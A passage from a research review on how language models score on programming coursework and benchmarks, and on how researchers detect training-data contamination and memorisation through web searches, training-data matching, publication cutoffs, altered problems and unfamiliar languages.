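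Models also still overlook requirements that matter for grading but not for the program's main purpose. In all three versions of the first Tartu test, ChatGPT-5.2 failed to specify a file's encoding, which determines how a program turns stored bytes into letters. In all three versions of the second test, it made methods accessible from outside their class when the instructions implied that they should be private. ChatGPT-3.5 also made both mistakes in every version. The deductions are now small, since ChatGPT-5.2 scored 15.75 on each version of the first test and 15 on each version of the second, but an autograder that gave no partial credit would have failed all six programs.

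Lepp and Kaimre also found, in both years, that the systems often gave only one correct answer to exam questions that asked for every possible answer. For example, they would suggest `public` for a gap in the code without mentioning the other keywords that would fit.

The 2023 tests of GPT-4 on the Python courses used only text questions, so they could not reveal that models have trouble with pictures. The Tartu graphics questions show what a program draws on the screen. The systems could often describe the correct picture in words but then chose the wrong one from a screenshot, or confused the positions of a square and a circle. Screenshots of written questions caused much less trouble. Chen and colleagues compared them with plain text in two of their engineering courses and found similar scores for most models, although GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes misread equations and numbers.

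In 2023, GPT-4 lost the most points on projects with big data files, debuggers and terminal commands. It is less clear whether newer models do better on these projects, because neither the Tartu tests nor the 24 engineering assignments repeat them. Savelka and colleagues pointed out at the time that developers could connect a model to such tools, which would give it much of the information GPT-4 lacked. Anyone running a new test would have to report whether the model had this access, because otherwise a higher score could come from either a better model or access to the files.

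*The Lazy Student's Dream* (2025) tested ChatGPT on all 115 pieces of work in a control systems course, including Python programming, mathematics and written reports. ChatGPT earned 82.24%, slightly below the class average of 84.99%. It did best on structured assignments and worst on open-ended projects, where students have to decide for themselves what a good solution should do.

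## Finding out whether solutions were in the training data

Savelka and colleagues had some reason to believe that GPT-4 had not seen their course assessments, because no public data set contains them. Most other published scores come from problems that had been online for years. Only OpenAI can search GPT-4's training data, so other researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They have looked at where solutions were available, searched other models' training data for them, and checked whether models do worse on problems published after their training cutoff.

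The evidence makes it likely that GPT-4 had seen many public problems and answered some very hard ones from memory. It does not show how much memorisation raised the scores on easy exercises, which a capable model can solve with or without it.

### How solutions get into training data

Solutions can enter training data most directly through public code repositories. A developer who collects code from GitHub will probably also collect solutions to CodingBat's problems. Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, list several other routes. Blog posts and teaching materials repeat problems together with their solutions. When developers fine-tune a model, they train it further on a smaller collection of examples, which may contain questions like those in a test. Some developers may also add test problems on purpose to get a better score.

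*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) describes how newly published tests quickly turn up in other repositories, discussion forums and derived data sets. A new model may also learn a solution without being trained on the original file, if its developer trains it on the answers of an older model that has memorised the solution.

Precautions against training on test tasks can fail. Every file in BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, contains a "canary string", an unusual piece of text that lets developers find the files and leave them out of training data. OpenAI still discovered that parts of BIG-bench were accidentally in GPT-4's training data, and dropped the test from its results. Roberts, Thakur and colleagues point out in *To the Cutoff... and Beyond?* that canary strings work only if developers know about them and choose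 to check.

A more recent case is Olmo 3, whose developers publish its training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the logic puzzles in ZebraLogic in data from a late stage of training. The Olmo team had reported ZebraLogic results as a measure of the model's abilities, and corrected the error after learning of it.

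### Comparing public and unpublished problems

The simplest check is to search the web for the problems. Reddy M and Karmakar did this for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test. They searched for the first 150 characters of each question and looked at the top five results. They counted a question as contaminated if the results contained the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences.

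By that rule, 13.8% of the questions were contaminated. The correct answer alone appeared in the results for 25.3%, so the figure depends heavily on the rule. Reddy M and Karmakar warn that a search engine does not cover the same pages as a model's training data, and that finding a question on the web does not prove a model has memorised it.

They also tested the models directly by hiding either a wrong answer option or a word of the question and asking them to supply it. On average, this method flagged 72.5% of the same questions. Many of these may be false alarms, because a model can often guess a missing word from context. GPT-4o restored the hidden word in 62.1% of the questions but the exact wording of the wrong option in only 15.6%.

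Kiesler and Schiffner had already established that GitHub has solutions to all the CodingBat tasks. Their availability does not seem to explain GPT-4's 94.4%, because the model should then have done about as well on other public problems and much worse on unpublished ones, and it did neither.

The APPS data set is just as public and includes solutions. Prather and colleagues see a "large chance" that recent models were trained on such solutions, but GPT-4 solved only 62.9% of the introductory problems.

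The exam questions from the Codex study were probably new to GPT-4, at least as a set. Prather and colleagues had to ask the original researchers for them, and first released them publicly in 2023 with their replication. The original paper appeared in 2022, which was also after GPT-4's main training cutoff of September 2021. GPT-4's first program was correct, apart from formatting, on 87% of the 23 exam questions.

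Some of this material could still have entered GPT-4's training data earlier. Students had taken the exams and may have posted questions online. The original researchers had also sent every question to Codex through OpenAI's service in September 2021, and it is unknown whether OpenAI used any of that text for training. Most of the seven Rainfall variants, by contrast, are named after researchers who had already published versions of the problem, some of them decades ago.

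The comparison shows that public solutions do not guarantee a high score, and suggests that GPT-4 could do well without them. It cannot show how much those solutions helped, because the three sets also differ in difficulty. APPS is much harder than CodingBat, so GPT-4 could have memorised many solutions to both and still scored lower on APPS.

The exams are closer in difficulty, but they have too few questions for a precise estimate. With 20 of 23 programs correct, the 95% confidence interval is about 68% to 95%. If memorisation had raised GPT-4's CodingBat score from 80% to 94%, this comparison would not reveal it.

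GPT-4's mistakes on CodingBat provide a little more evidence. Two of its four rejected programs imported a library, which the site does not allow. A solution that had passed CodingBat's checks would have no imports, so GPT-4 was probably not copying an accepted solution in those two cases. Kiesler and Schiffner also noticed that GPT-4 sometimes added conditions the task did not need, and that both models often wrote a different program when asked again. This makes it less likely that GPT-4 was repeating a single stored solution to each problem, although GitHub has many different solutions it could have learned from.

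Searching the web for solutions can also miss contamination. OpenAI trained GPT-4 partly on licensed data that a search might not find, and some web pages may have disappeared since OpenAI collected them.

### Searching training data for matching text

A model's developer can search the training data directly. For GPT-4, OpenAI removed spaces and symbols from the text and picked three random 50-character passages from each test problem. It counted a problem as contaminated if any of these passages appeared in the training data, as happened for 25% of HumanEval. Chen and colleagues had written the HumanEval problems by hand, but they published them in July 2021, two months before GPT-4's main cutoff.

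GPT-4 solved 67.0% of all HumanEval problems and 65.58% of those without a match. These figures imply a score of about 71% on the matched problems, roughly 6 points higher than on the rest. With only about 41 matched problems, the interval for that difference runs from about −10 to +22 points. The check found no clear sign of inflation, but it could easily have missed a substantial effect.

OpenAI also searched only for text from the problem statements, not the solutions. The search could therefore match a page without an answer and miss a file that contained only the solution. OpenAI acknowledges that a small change within a passage is enough to prevent a match.

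Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024), in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, searched for the solutions instead. They used two open collections on which developers had trained several models. The Pile contains public text and code, and the Stack contains openly licensed source code. For each HumanEval problem and 500 of the MBPP problems, the search had three steps:

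1. Compare the reference solution with every passage of the same length in the code, and score each by how few characters would have to change.
2. Take the 500 closest passages and compare their structure with the solution's, using Dolos, a tool for detecting plagiarism in programming courses. Dolos ignores differences in variable names and spacing.
3. Keep the higher of the two scores, and count the solution as seen if any passage scored 100, a perfect match.

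Models did much better on the problems whose solutions had a perfect match in their training data:

| Problems | Training data | Solutions found | Model | Score on seen problems | Score on unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | The Pile | 20 of 164 (12.2%) | CodeGen-NL-16B | 60.0% | 8.3% |
| HumanEval | The Stack | 31 of 164 (18.9%) | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 64.5% | 22.6% |
| MBPP | The Stack | 104 of 500 (20.8%) | StarCoderBase-15.5B | 71.2% | 33.8% |

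The Stack's developers had already tried to remove material from both tests by matching text, so this search found solutions that theirs had missed.

A model's higher score on problems it has seen does not prove that the training data helped, because those problems may also be easier. Easy problems have short, common solutions, which are easier for a model to write and more likely to appear in any large collection of code. Riddell and colleagues tested this explanation with CodeGen-NL, which was trained on the Pile but not the Stack. If the 104 MBPP problems with solutions in the Stack were simply easier, CodeGen-NL should also have done better on them. Instead it solved 11.5% of them, compared with about 22% of the others.

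This is good evidence that having similar code in its training data helped StarCoderBase on MBPP. The same test does not work for HumanEval, because 16 of the 20 solutions found in the Pile were also in the Stack. That leaves too few problems with solutions in only one of the two datasets, so the large gaps on HumanEval could be partly due to the difficulty of the problems.

Contamination can also distort comparisons between models. On all 500 MBPP problems, StarCoderBase scored 23.8 points higher than Pythia-12B, a model trained on the Pile. When Riddell and colleagues removed, for each model, the problems with a match above 80, StarCoderBase's lead fell to 13.9 points. The order of the three models they compared did not change, but *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (2024) reports that rankings differed between contaminated and uncontaminated tests.

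### Problems with one natural solution

Many easy problems have only one natural solution, so a match with the training data may be a coincidence. One MBPP problem is to find the closest smaller number than n, and the reference solution returns `N - 1`, an expression programmers often write for other reasons. Riddell and colleagues found at least ten matches for the solution, but StarCoderBase still got the problem wrong. They suggest that a model may struggle to connect such simple code with any particular problem statement.

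The scores can also be misleading when the code is longer. Another MBPP problem is to count the positive numbers in a list. The highest-scoring match in the Stack was a function that counts numbers less than or equal to zero, which is nearly the opposite. It scored 100 because it has the same structure. A function that counts the positive values in a dictionary is much closer to the task, but scored only 73.

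The one-line solution to near_ten could cause the same kind of false alarm. A search for that line would also miss Dixon's solution, which loops through the neighbouring numbers.

This objection also applies to comparing a model's output with the reference solution. *The Fault in our Stars* (2024) uses a tool for finding copied code to compare generated programs with HumanEval's reference solutions, and treats a match as a sign that the model has probably memorised the solution. That inference is reasonable for a long program with unusual choices, but weak for a one-line function that most competent programmers would write the same way.

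Matching details that the task does not require are better evidence of memorisation. For example, the reference solution for counting positive numbers wrongly includes zero. If a model made the same mistake, that would be more reason to suspect memorisation than if it correctly returned `N - 1`, although a person could also make that mistake independently.

The objection does not explain StarCoderBase's results on MBPP. Problems with one obvious solution should have been easier for CodeGen-NL too, but it did worse on them.

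Searches for solutions can also miss copies for other reasons. Riddell and colleagues had only one reference solution per problem and searched only part of each collection, leaving out versions in other languages such as Java. Neither Dolos nor the character comparison is sufficient alone. In one case, Dolos gave an almost exact copy a score of 0 because most of its lines were marked as comments, while the character comparison gave it 91. Riddell and colleagues describe their counts as a minimum, but the counts include false matches, so the true number of leaked solutions could also be lower.

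### Problems published before and after the cutoff

A model's training cutoff lets researchers look for contamination without seeing the training data. If a model has memorised solutions, it should do worse on problems published after the cutoff. Horace He, a software engineer, noticed such a drop in March 2023, when he tried GPT-4 on some of the easiest Codeforces problems. It solved all ten from before 2021 and none of ten recent ones.

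Roberts and colleagues examined this on a larger scale, using Codeforces problems from 2010 to 2023 and Project Euler problems from 2001 to 2023. On Codeforces, the models wrote programs and were scored on the share of test cases passed. Project Euler is a website of difficult mathematical puzzles, most of which have a single number as the answer. The models had to give the answer directly, without running any code.

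None of the models solved any of the 73 Project Euler problems published after September 2021. They solved some of the older ones, probably in part by recalling published answers. Each answer is a number that people normally write a program to find, and a model that could calculate these numbers without one should have solved at least a few of the newer problems.

Roberts and colleagues also counted how often each problem's name or number appeared in public GitHub repositories. They then estimated how these mentions affected the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure), adjusting for each site's difficulty rating. For problems from before the cutoff, each one-unit increase in the logarithm of the number of mentions raised GPT-4's odds by 4.5% on Codeforces and 47.8% on Project Euler. Such an increase would raise a 50% chance of success to about 51% on Codeforces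 and 60% on Project Euler.

Among Codeforces problems published after the cutoff, this association disappeared for GPT-4. A weak one remained for GPT-3.5, perhaps because OpenAI had used some of these problems in that model's later training. No model solved any of the newer Project Euler problems, so the association could not be measured there.

One would expect this pattern if GPT-4 had learned from solutions on GitHub, but the effect on Codeforces was small. If the logarithm is natural, a hundred times as many mentions would raise a 50% chance of success to only about 55%.

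Two further tests did not support the idea that the models had memorised whole problem pages. When a problem had more GitHub mentions, the models were no better at naming its title and were worse at listing its Codeforces tags, which are short labels for topic and method. Roberts and colleagues suggest that people rarely copy the tags along with a problem, since they are not part of its description.

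Newer problems can also be harder for reasons unrelated to training, and lower scores on them could then be mistaken for evidence that solutions to older problems were in the training data. Roberts and colleagues found no significant change in the mix of topics or difficulty ratings after the cutoff, but the median length of test inputs rose from 18 to 38 characters for public test cases and from 21 to 27 for private ones. Other differences between old and new problems may have gone unnoticed.

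The method can also miss contamination. A model's developers may add newer data in later training, and a problem published after the cutoff may reuse an old idea. The count of mentions would miss solutions on GitHub that do not name the problem.

This method is hard to apply to course exercises because few have a reliable publication date, and teachers often reuse old ones. Tests such as HumanEval and MBPP were each published all at once, so they have no newer problems to compare with older ones.

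The results on Codeforces and Project Euler are also a poor guide to the size of the effect on easier problems. Suppose a model can recall correct solutions to a share m of the problems and solves the others with probability p. If the recalled problems are no easier or harder than the rest, then:

score = m + (1 − m)p

increase due to memorisation = m(1 − p)

Memorizing half the solutions to a hard test would raise a model's score from 10% to 55%. On an easy test where the model could already solve 90% of the problems without memorization, it would raise the score by only 5 points, to 95%.

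CodingBat is much closer to the easy test. Suppose GPT-4 could have solved 87% of its tasks without having seen them, as it did with the exam questions once someone had repaired the formatting. Memorisation could then have added at most 13 points, and GPT-4 would have needed to remember solutions to a little over half the tasks to reach 94.4%. If it could have solved 94% unaided, it would not have needed to remember any. We can't tell from the score alone which is true.

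### Reworded copies

A model may also have trained on a version of a test problem with different wording or different code. Spiesberger and colleagues call this soft contamination. They count a training example as a duplicate if its task is the same as the test problem or more general, or if it contains the idea needed to solve the test problem.

One MBPP problem, for example, is to write a function that flattens a nested list, so that `[1, [2, 3]]` becomes `[1, 2, 3]`. The reference solution keeps a list of the parts it still has to process. Spiesberger and colleagues found a training example that does the same with a function that calls itself on each inner list. The two programs have little text in common.

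They searched about 260 gigabytes of Olmo 3's training data, made up of a random 1% of the material from the main stage of training and all the data from the later stages. They first converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. For each test problem, they took the 100 closest examples from each of five training data sets. They then used Gemini 3 Flash, an AI model, to classify each example as a duplicate or not, and the stronger Gemini 3 Pro to check those flagged as duplicates.

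Every MBPP problem had at least one duplicate, as did 75.9% of the Codeforces problems. The usual filters would have removed very few of them:

| Filter | Duplicates removed, MBPP | Duplicates removed, Codeforces |
|---|---|---|
| 50-character match, as used for GPT-4 | 0.27% | 6.52% |
| Olmo 3's own filter | 0.10% | 5.83% |
| All the tested filters combined | 0.57% | 10.87% |

If GPT-4's training data were similar, OpenAI's check would have missed nearly all the reworded copies. The training data may therefore have included a reworded copy of a HumanEval problem even if the problem had no 50-character match.

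Spiesberger and colleagues checked the AI judge against 190 pairs they had labelled by hand. It missed 16.5% of the MBPP examples that covered part of a problem, and 30.4% of those for Codeforces. It also accepted up to 5.5% of the pairs that were not duplicates. With 500 candidates for each problem, that rate would produce about 27 false duplicates per problem.

The final error rate must have been much lower, at least for Codeforces, because otherwise almost every problem there would have been marked as having a duplicate. If the errors were independent, a false-alarm rate of about 0.3% would produce the 75.9% by chance. For MBPP, errors probably don't explain the overall result, since about 40% of the closest matches counted as duplicates, but a few of the problems may have had only false duplicates.

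Spiesberger and colleagues then measured the effect on scores by training Olmo 3 further on copies of half the MBPP problems. They tested it on both halves and on HumanEval, and compared the results with its score of 46.4% on MBPP before the extra training:

| Extra training | MBPP problems with copies | Other MBPP problems | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| Exact copies | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
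| Reworded copies | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |
| Similar examples that were not duplicates | – | 48.8% | 53.1% |

Exact copies helped mainly with the problems that Olmo 3 had seen, as expected from memorisation. Reworded copies appeared to help about equally with both halves. The 7-point gain on the other MBPP problems could be due to chance, because each score has a standard error of more than 3 points. The gain of nearly 12 points on HumanEval is somewhat stronger evidence that the benefit extended beyond the copied problems.

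In such a case it is hard to distinguish contamination from learning. The training answers came with explanations by Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model, and Olmo 3 may simply have become better at writing short Python functions. Students also do better on an exam after practising on similar exercises, and people don't usually consider their results invalid for that reason.

Spiesberger and colleagues found a narrower benefit on MuSR, a test of reasoning about short stories. Olmo 3's training data contained no duplicates of MuSR problems, so they added reworded copies of half the problems at a rate based on what they had found for MBPP. Olmo 3 and two models from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other half than they did after the same training without the copies. For Olmo 3, the benefit mostly did not carry over to a related test, but that test was so hard that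 the model was close to guessing, so an improvement might not have shown up in its score.

These figures do not apply directly to GPT-4. Olmo 3 is a much smaller model with newer training data, and developers now often use models to write reworded examples in bulk. GPT-4's training data is mostly from before September 2021, so it may have contained fewer reworded copies of each problem.

Even so, a first programming course covers few ideas, and teachers have been writing exercises about them for decades. An exercise to check whether a number is within 1 of a multiple of 5 would probably count as a duplicate of near_ten, since the same use of the remainder solves both. By this standard, it may be impossible to find an ordinary introductory problem that is entirely new to a model trained on much of the public web.

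## Testing with new problems, altered problems and unfamiliar languages

Researchers also test for memorisation by giving models problems for which a remembered answer should be of little use. They have changed old problems so that the published solutions no longer work, collected problems released after a model's training cutoff, and asked for programs in languages with little public code.

Scores usually fall when models are tested on new problems, altered problems or unfamiliar languages. In 2022 Codex failed 17 of 20 altered problems. GPT-4 solved about 88% of easy LeetCode problems from before its training cutoff and 66% of later ones. Memorisation is one explanation for such a drop, but the new problems may also be harder, or the training data may have included too little code in the language.

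### A small change to near_ten

CodingBat's near_ten problem requires True if a number is within 2 of a multiple of 10. Suppose a researcher changes the 10 to 7 and leaves everything else alone. A model that recites the published solution would still write `num % 10 <= 2 or num % 10 >= 8`. A model that works out the answer would use the fact that numbers within 2 of a multiple of 7 leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2, 5 or 6:

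```python
def near_seven(num):
    return num % 7 <= 2 or num % 7 >= 5
```

A third model might change only part of the published solution and write `num % 7 <= 2 or num % 7 >= 8`. The remainder after division by 7 is at most 6, so the second condition is never true.

| Input | Required output | Correct program | Recited program | Partly adapted program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | True | True | True | **False** |
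| 17 | False | False | False | False |
| 19 | True | True | True | **False** |
| 10 | False | False | **True** | False |
| 5 | True | True | **False** | **False** |

The first three inputs are CodingBat's own examples, and they happen to require the same outputs in both versions. A researcher who tested the recited program on only those three would find no errors, because it fails only on the last two.

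The recited program suggests memorisation, because an ordinary mistake would rarely produce a program that is wrong for the new problem but exactly right for the old one. The partly adapted program is weaker evidence, because a student who had never seen the original problem could make the same mistake. A correct answer does not rule out memorisation, since a model may remember the old solution and adapt it properly.

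### Codex on altered HackerRank problems

*Codex Hacks HackerRank* (Karmakar and D'Ambros, 2022) tested Codex on 115 Python problems from HackerRank, a competitive programming site, and checked the programs with the site's own tests. Codex solved 111 of the problems (96%) at the first attempt. Twenty of the problems were easy to turn into variants with a different task, and Codex solved only three of these variants.

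One original problem required the sum of the elements in a set. When the problem was changed to require the product, Codex again wrote a program for the sum.

The confidence interval for a success rate of 3 out of 20 is about 5% to 36%, so chance cannot explain the drop. Extra difficulty does not convincingly explain it for the set problem, because computing a product takes only a short loop. Karmakar and D'Ambros report that Codex often returned the solution to the original problem, but they do not count how many of the 17 failures were of this kind.

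They also removed information that a programmer would need:

| Prompt | Problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Full statement, first attempt | 115 | 111 (96%) |
| No input or output format | 100 | 84 (84%) |
| First sentence only, with no task in it | 88 | 33 (38%) |
| Different task | 20 | 3 (15%) |

In the second and third rows, success suggests that the model had seen the original problem before. One prompt mentioned only that a Dr. John Wesley had a spreadsheet of student IDs, marks, classes and names. Codex wrote the complete program for the original problem, which was to calculate the average mark. Averaging the marks could have been a guess, but the program also used the exact input format, which would have been hard to guess.

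The 84% is weaker evidence of memorisation, because many problems on such sites use similar input formats and a model could learn these conventions. The 33 programs written from a single sentence are strong evidence that Codex had memorised solutions, but they do not show that it would have failed those problems if they had not been in its training data.

Other variants gave mixed results. In Fizz Buzz, a common interview exercise, a program tests a range of numbers for divisibility by two factors, usually 3 and 5. Codex wrote correct programs for almost all the other factors the researchers tried. Familiarity with the standard version did not stop it from adapting the solution, although it may have seen other versions too.

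Codex also solved a HumanEval problem on the logical operation XOR but failed when the researchers changed the operation to NAND or XNOR. Codex probably hadn't memorised the XOR solution, because OpenAI had kept HumanEval out of its training data. It may have seen fewer examples of the rarer operations in training.

### The same problem with a different story

An alteration can also leave the required program unchanged. In *DyCodeEval*, Chen, Pusarla and Ray (2025) rewrote HumanEval and MBPP problems with a new setting but the same logic. One original problem is to split a string of words separated by commas or spaces. In the new version, a developer needs the same program to extract the words from users' social media posts.

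To produce the new versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet proposed settings such as banking or healthcare, assigned a meaning to each input, and rewrote the statement to fit. It then compared the result with the original statement and solution. The researchers added a human check.

To see whether the method could detect memorisation, they deliberately trained small models on the test problems. The table gives their pass@3 scores. On the rewritten versions, each program answered a different rewording:

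| Model | Original problems, before training on them | Original problems, after | Rewritten problems, before | Rewritten problems, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22% | 82% | 17% | 13% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35% | 88% | 31% | 24% |

The extra training added at least 53 points on the original problems and nothing on the rewritten ones. For these models, success depended on recognising the wording. The result is a useful check on the method because the researchers knew what the models had been trained on.

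Six ordinary models also scored 4 to 11 points lower on the rewritten problems. Memorisation may have contributed, but the new statements sometimes contained confusing extra information, and about 5% of a sample checked by hand did not match the original problems. A drop of a few points is therefore weak evidence of memorisation.

Chen, Pusarla and Ray looked for models whose scores fell further than their results on the original problems would predict. Only Qwen2.5-Coder-7B did so on both HumanEval and MBPP, and they suggest that it may be contaminated. Their list of tested models does not include GPT-4.

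The method can also miss contamination. If a model had learned a general technique from copies of a test problem, it could apply that technique to the rewritten version, and its score would not drop.

A much larger drop can occur without any memorisation. *BenchEvolver* (2026) describes a system that changes a problem's solution, then writes a new statement and tests to match. The changes are meant to make the old algorithm insufficient, and the system keeps a new problem only if the target models do worse on it. GPT-5.5 scored 97.1% on a set of hard contest problems and 62.3% on their altered versions. Since the system selected the new problems for their difficulty, that drop does not measure how much GPT-5.5 had memorised.

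### GPT-4 on older and newer LeetCode problems

In *Unmasking the Giant*, Arefin, Heya and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 the same 723 LeetCode problems, divided into those published before the models' September 2021 cutoff and those published after. They then repeated the test on 673 problems with the constraints and examples removed. For comparison, they recorded the share of human submissions that LeetCode had accepted.

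| | Older problems | Newer problems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, complete statement | 65.3% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4, no constraints or examples | 64.2% | 18.6% |
| GPT-3.5, complete statement | 52.9% | 12.6% |
| GPT-3.5, no constraints or examples | 54.8% | 10.3% |
| Human submissions | 51.2% | 44.8% |

GPT-4 scored 39 points lower on the newer problems, while the human rate was only 6 points lower. The newer problems may therefore be slightly harder, but difficulty probably explains only a small part of GPT-4's drop.

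But the comparison with people has weaknesses. Human users can look up solutions to old problems too, and the people who attempt new problems may differ from those who attempted old ones. A problem can also be harder for a model than for people, for example because it needs a less common technique.

Leaving out the constraints and examples lowered GPT-4's score by only 1 point on the older problems but by 8 points on the newer ones. GPT-4 may have already known the older problems and not needed the missing details. But older problems may also be more conventional, so that a model could guess the details without having seen that particular problem. Arefin and colleagues suggest that the results reflect a combination of the two.

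Only 96 of the 723 problems were labelled easy. Arefin and colleagues give separate percentages for algorithms, data structures and strings, but the number of problems in each topic implies the following totals:

| Easy problems | Older | Newer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 59 of 67 (88%) | 19 of 29 (66%) |
| GPT-3.5 | 57 of 67 (85%) | 12 of 29 (41%) |
| Human submissions | 63% | 60% |

GPT-4's rate on easy problems fell by about 23 points, with an interval from roughly 5 to 42, while the human rate hardly changed. This is some of the best evidence that GPT-4 benefited, even on easy problems, from having seen older problems or similar ones.

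GPT-4 also solved many problems it had probably not seen. Its lead over GPT-3.5 was only 3 points on the older easy problems but 24 points on the newer ones. The size of that larger lead is uncertain because there were few newer problems, but a test of old problems may have hidden a real difference between the models.

GPT-4 might have lost less on new first-course exercises, which are often easier than LeetCode's.

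### Dated contest problems

LiveCodeBench makes this kind of comparison easier to repeat. Its problems come from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, and each has a contest date, so an evaluator can choose only problems published after a model's training cutoff. According to *Multi-LCB* (Ivanova, Zadorozhny and colleagues, 2026), the model receives the problem statement with sample inputs and outputs, and its program has to pass every public and hidden test.

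Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *CurveShift*, analysed results for 66 older and newer models on 1,055 of these problems:

| Difficulty | Problems | Success rate across all 66 models |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 322 | 83% |
| Medium | 383 | 45% |
| Hard | 350 | 18% |

The strongest models now do much better than these averages. *BenchEvolver* cites earlier reports that their success rate on the newest easy problems is more than 99%. Claude Fable 5.1 came first in Vals AI's *LiveCodeBench* (2026), a ranking updated on September 1, 2026, with 90.52% across all difficulty levels. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models because scores are too close to the maximum.

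A contest problem is guaranteed to be new only to models that finished training before the contest. The most recent problems in the results of Ivanova and colleagues are from May 2025. A model released in the second half of 2026 may have trained on these problems and their solutions, so a score above 99% could partly reflect memorisation.

The altered contest problems in *BenchEvolver* are better evidence that recent models can solve new problems. GPT-5.5 solved 80.0% of the altered medium problems and 62.3% of the altered hard ones. It could not have copied complete solutions from the original contests, because the altered problems required different algorithms. The altered problems are also far harder than ordinary first-course exercises.

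### Languages with few programs to learn from

Researchers can also keep the problem and change the programming language. A model that has memorised a Python solution cannot submit it unchanged in a different language, though it may be able to translate it.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models on 80 problems in Python, JavaScript and five esoteric languages, which people design as experiments or jokes rather than for practical use. The esoteric languages were Brainfuck, which has only eight commands; Whitespace, whose programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks; Shakespeare, whose programs resemble plays; Befunge-98; and Unlambda. The prompts included documentation for the language, and each program had to pass six test cases.

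The best models solved all 80 problems in both Python and JavaScript. The highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or nine problems, which GPT-5.4 solved in Befunge-98 with up to five rounds of feedback from the software that ran its programs. Every problem that any model solved in an esoteric language was among the 20 easiest.

The five languages can in principle express the same algorithms as Python, but they make the same problem much harder to solve. A Python program can add two numbers in one line, while a Brainfuck program has to read the numbers one character at a time, assemble their values from the digits, and convert the sum back into characters. This added difficulty is one reason the drop does not mean that the models had memorised 89% of their Python solutions.

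Sharma and Chopra emphasise how little code the models have to learn from. They counted 684,596 GitHub repositories labelled as Python, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck, 125 for Whitespace and 86 for Befunge-98. However, the models did best in Befunge-98 and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has more repositories, so the amount of public code cannot be the only reason for the low scores.

The errors also differed between languages. In Whitespace, Unlambda and Shakespeare, 70% to 100% of GPT-5.4's attempts without examples or feedback failed before the program could run. Its Brainfuck and Befunge-98 programs more often ran but gave wrong answers. An attempt that fails because the program is invalid gives little indication of whether the model can work out a solution to the problem.

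Three solved examples in the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points. Sharma and Chopra contrast this with an earlier experiment on Pyth, a language related to Python, in which examples raised accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%. Examples may help more when the new language is related to one the model can already write.

### The same new problems in twelve languages

The comparison by Ivanova and colleagues can separate the effect of practice in a language from the effect of memorised answers. They gave models the same LiveCodeBench problems in 12 widely used languages. One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, came out in January 2025, before the problems from February to May 2025 appeared.

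It solved 39.4% of those problems in Python, 33.2% in Java and 11.9% in Go. The model was evidently better at writing Python than Go, perhaps because it was trained on more Python. Memorised solutions cannot explain the difference, because none existed when the model was trained, and the problems were equally difficult in each language.

Other models showed smaller differences. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, scored 71.1% in Python, 72.3% in C++ and 69.9% in Go, but 54.1% in Scala. A model's score in one unfamiliar language can therefore be a poor guide to how well it solves problems in general.

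### A functional programming course

*Evaluating LLMs in the Context of a Functional Programming Course* (Zhang, Pientka and Si, 2026) used homework from a second-year course at McGill University. Students write in OCaml, a language in which programs rely heavily on functions and often use recursion instead of loops. The homework has ten assignments with 53 tasks in total. Each model received one whole assignment at a time and answered each one five times.

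The highest grade, Mastery, required a program to pass every test, follow the instructions and contain no unnecessary code. The best models reached it about 70% to 74% of the time:

| Model | Mastery | Code that did not compile or could not be graded |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 73.6% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 71.3% | 12.1% |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 11.7% |
| Average of all nine models | 52.6% | – |

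Zhang and colleagues contrast these results with scores above 90% on short Python and Java tests, but describe the comparison as only indicative. The McGill course is more advanced than a first programming course, and its last two assignments involve writing parts of a type checker and an interpreter. Grading was also stricter, and the models had to complete several related tasks at once.

Basic OCaml errors account for only part of the gap. If GPT-4o had earned Mastery for every answer that could not be graded, it would have reached 81.5%. Many of its other failures came from programs that compiled but did not do what the assignment required. Some of these failures may still reflect limited training on OCaml, since a model can produce valid syntax in a language without using the language's usual methods well.

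The models also did worse on assignments about programming language theory than on basic tasks, although both kinds were in OCaml, which suggests that the difficulty of the course mattered. The study did not compare public assignments with unpublished ones, so it cannot show how much memorisation contributed to the scores. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so the results should not be taken as the limits of current models.

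### What a controlled test would hold fixed

A better test of memorisation would use two groups of problems, one public before the model's training cutoff and one that has never been online. Each problem would have an original and an altered version. Researchers could then compare how much the alteration lowers the score in each group:

estimated benefit from memorisation = (public original − public altered) − (unpublished original − unpublished altered)

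Suppose a model scores 94% on public problems and 80% on altered versions of them, a drop of 14 points. On unpublished problems, it scores 87% on the originals and 81% on the altered versions, a drop of 6 points. The model cannot have memorised the unpublished originals, so it probably lost those 6 points because the altered wording is harder or less clear. The other 8 points of the first drop are an estimate of how much the model gained from having seen the public problems.

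This calculation works only if the two groups are otherwise comparable. Researchers would need to hold several things fixed:

- the difficulty of the problems, measured with students who have not seen either version;
- the programming language and the techniques required;
- the length and clarity of the statements, and the amount of information they contain;
- the strength of the test cases, including inputs on which the original solution fails when the task has changed;
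- the model version, prompt, settings and number of attempts.

Researchers who test models on altered problems should also record how often a wrong program solves the original problem. These cases are the most direct evidence of recitation, and the percentage of problems solved can hide them if it is reported alone.

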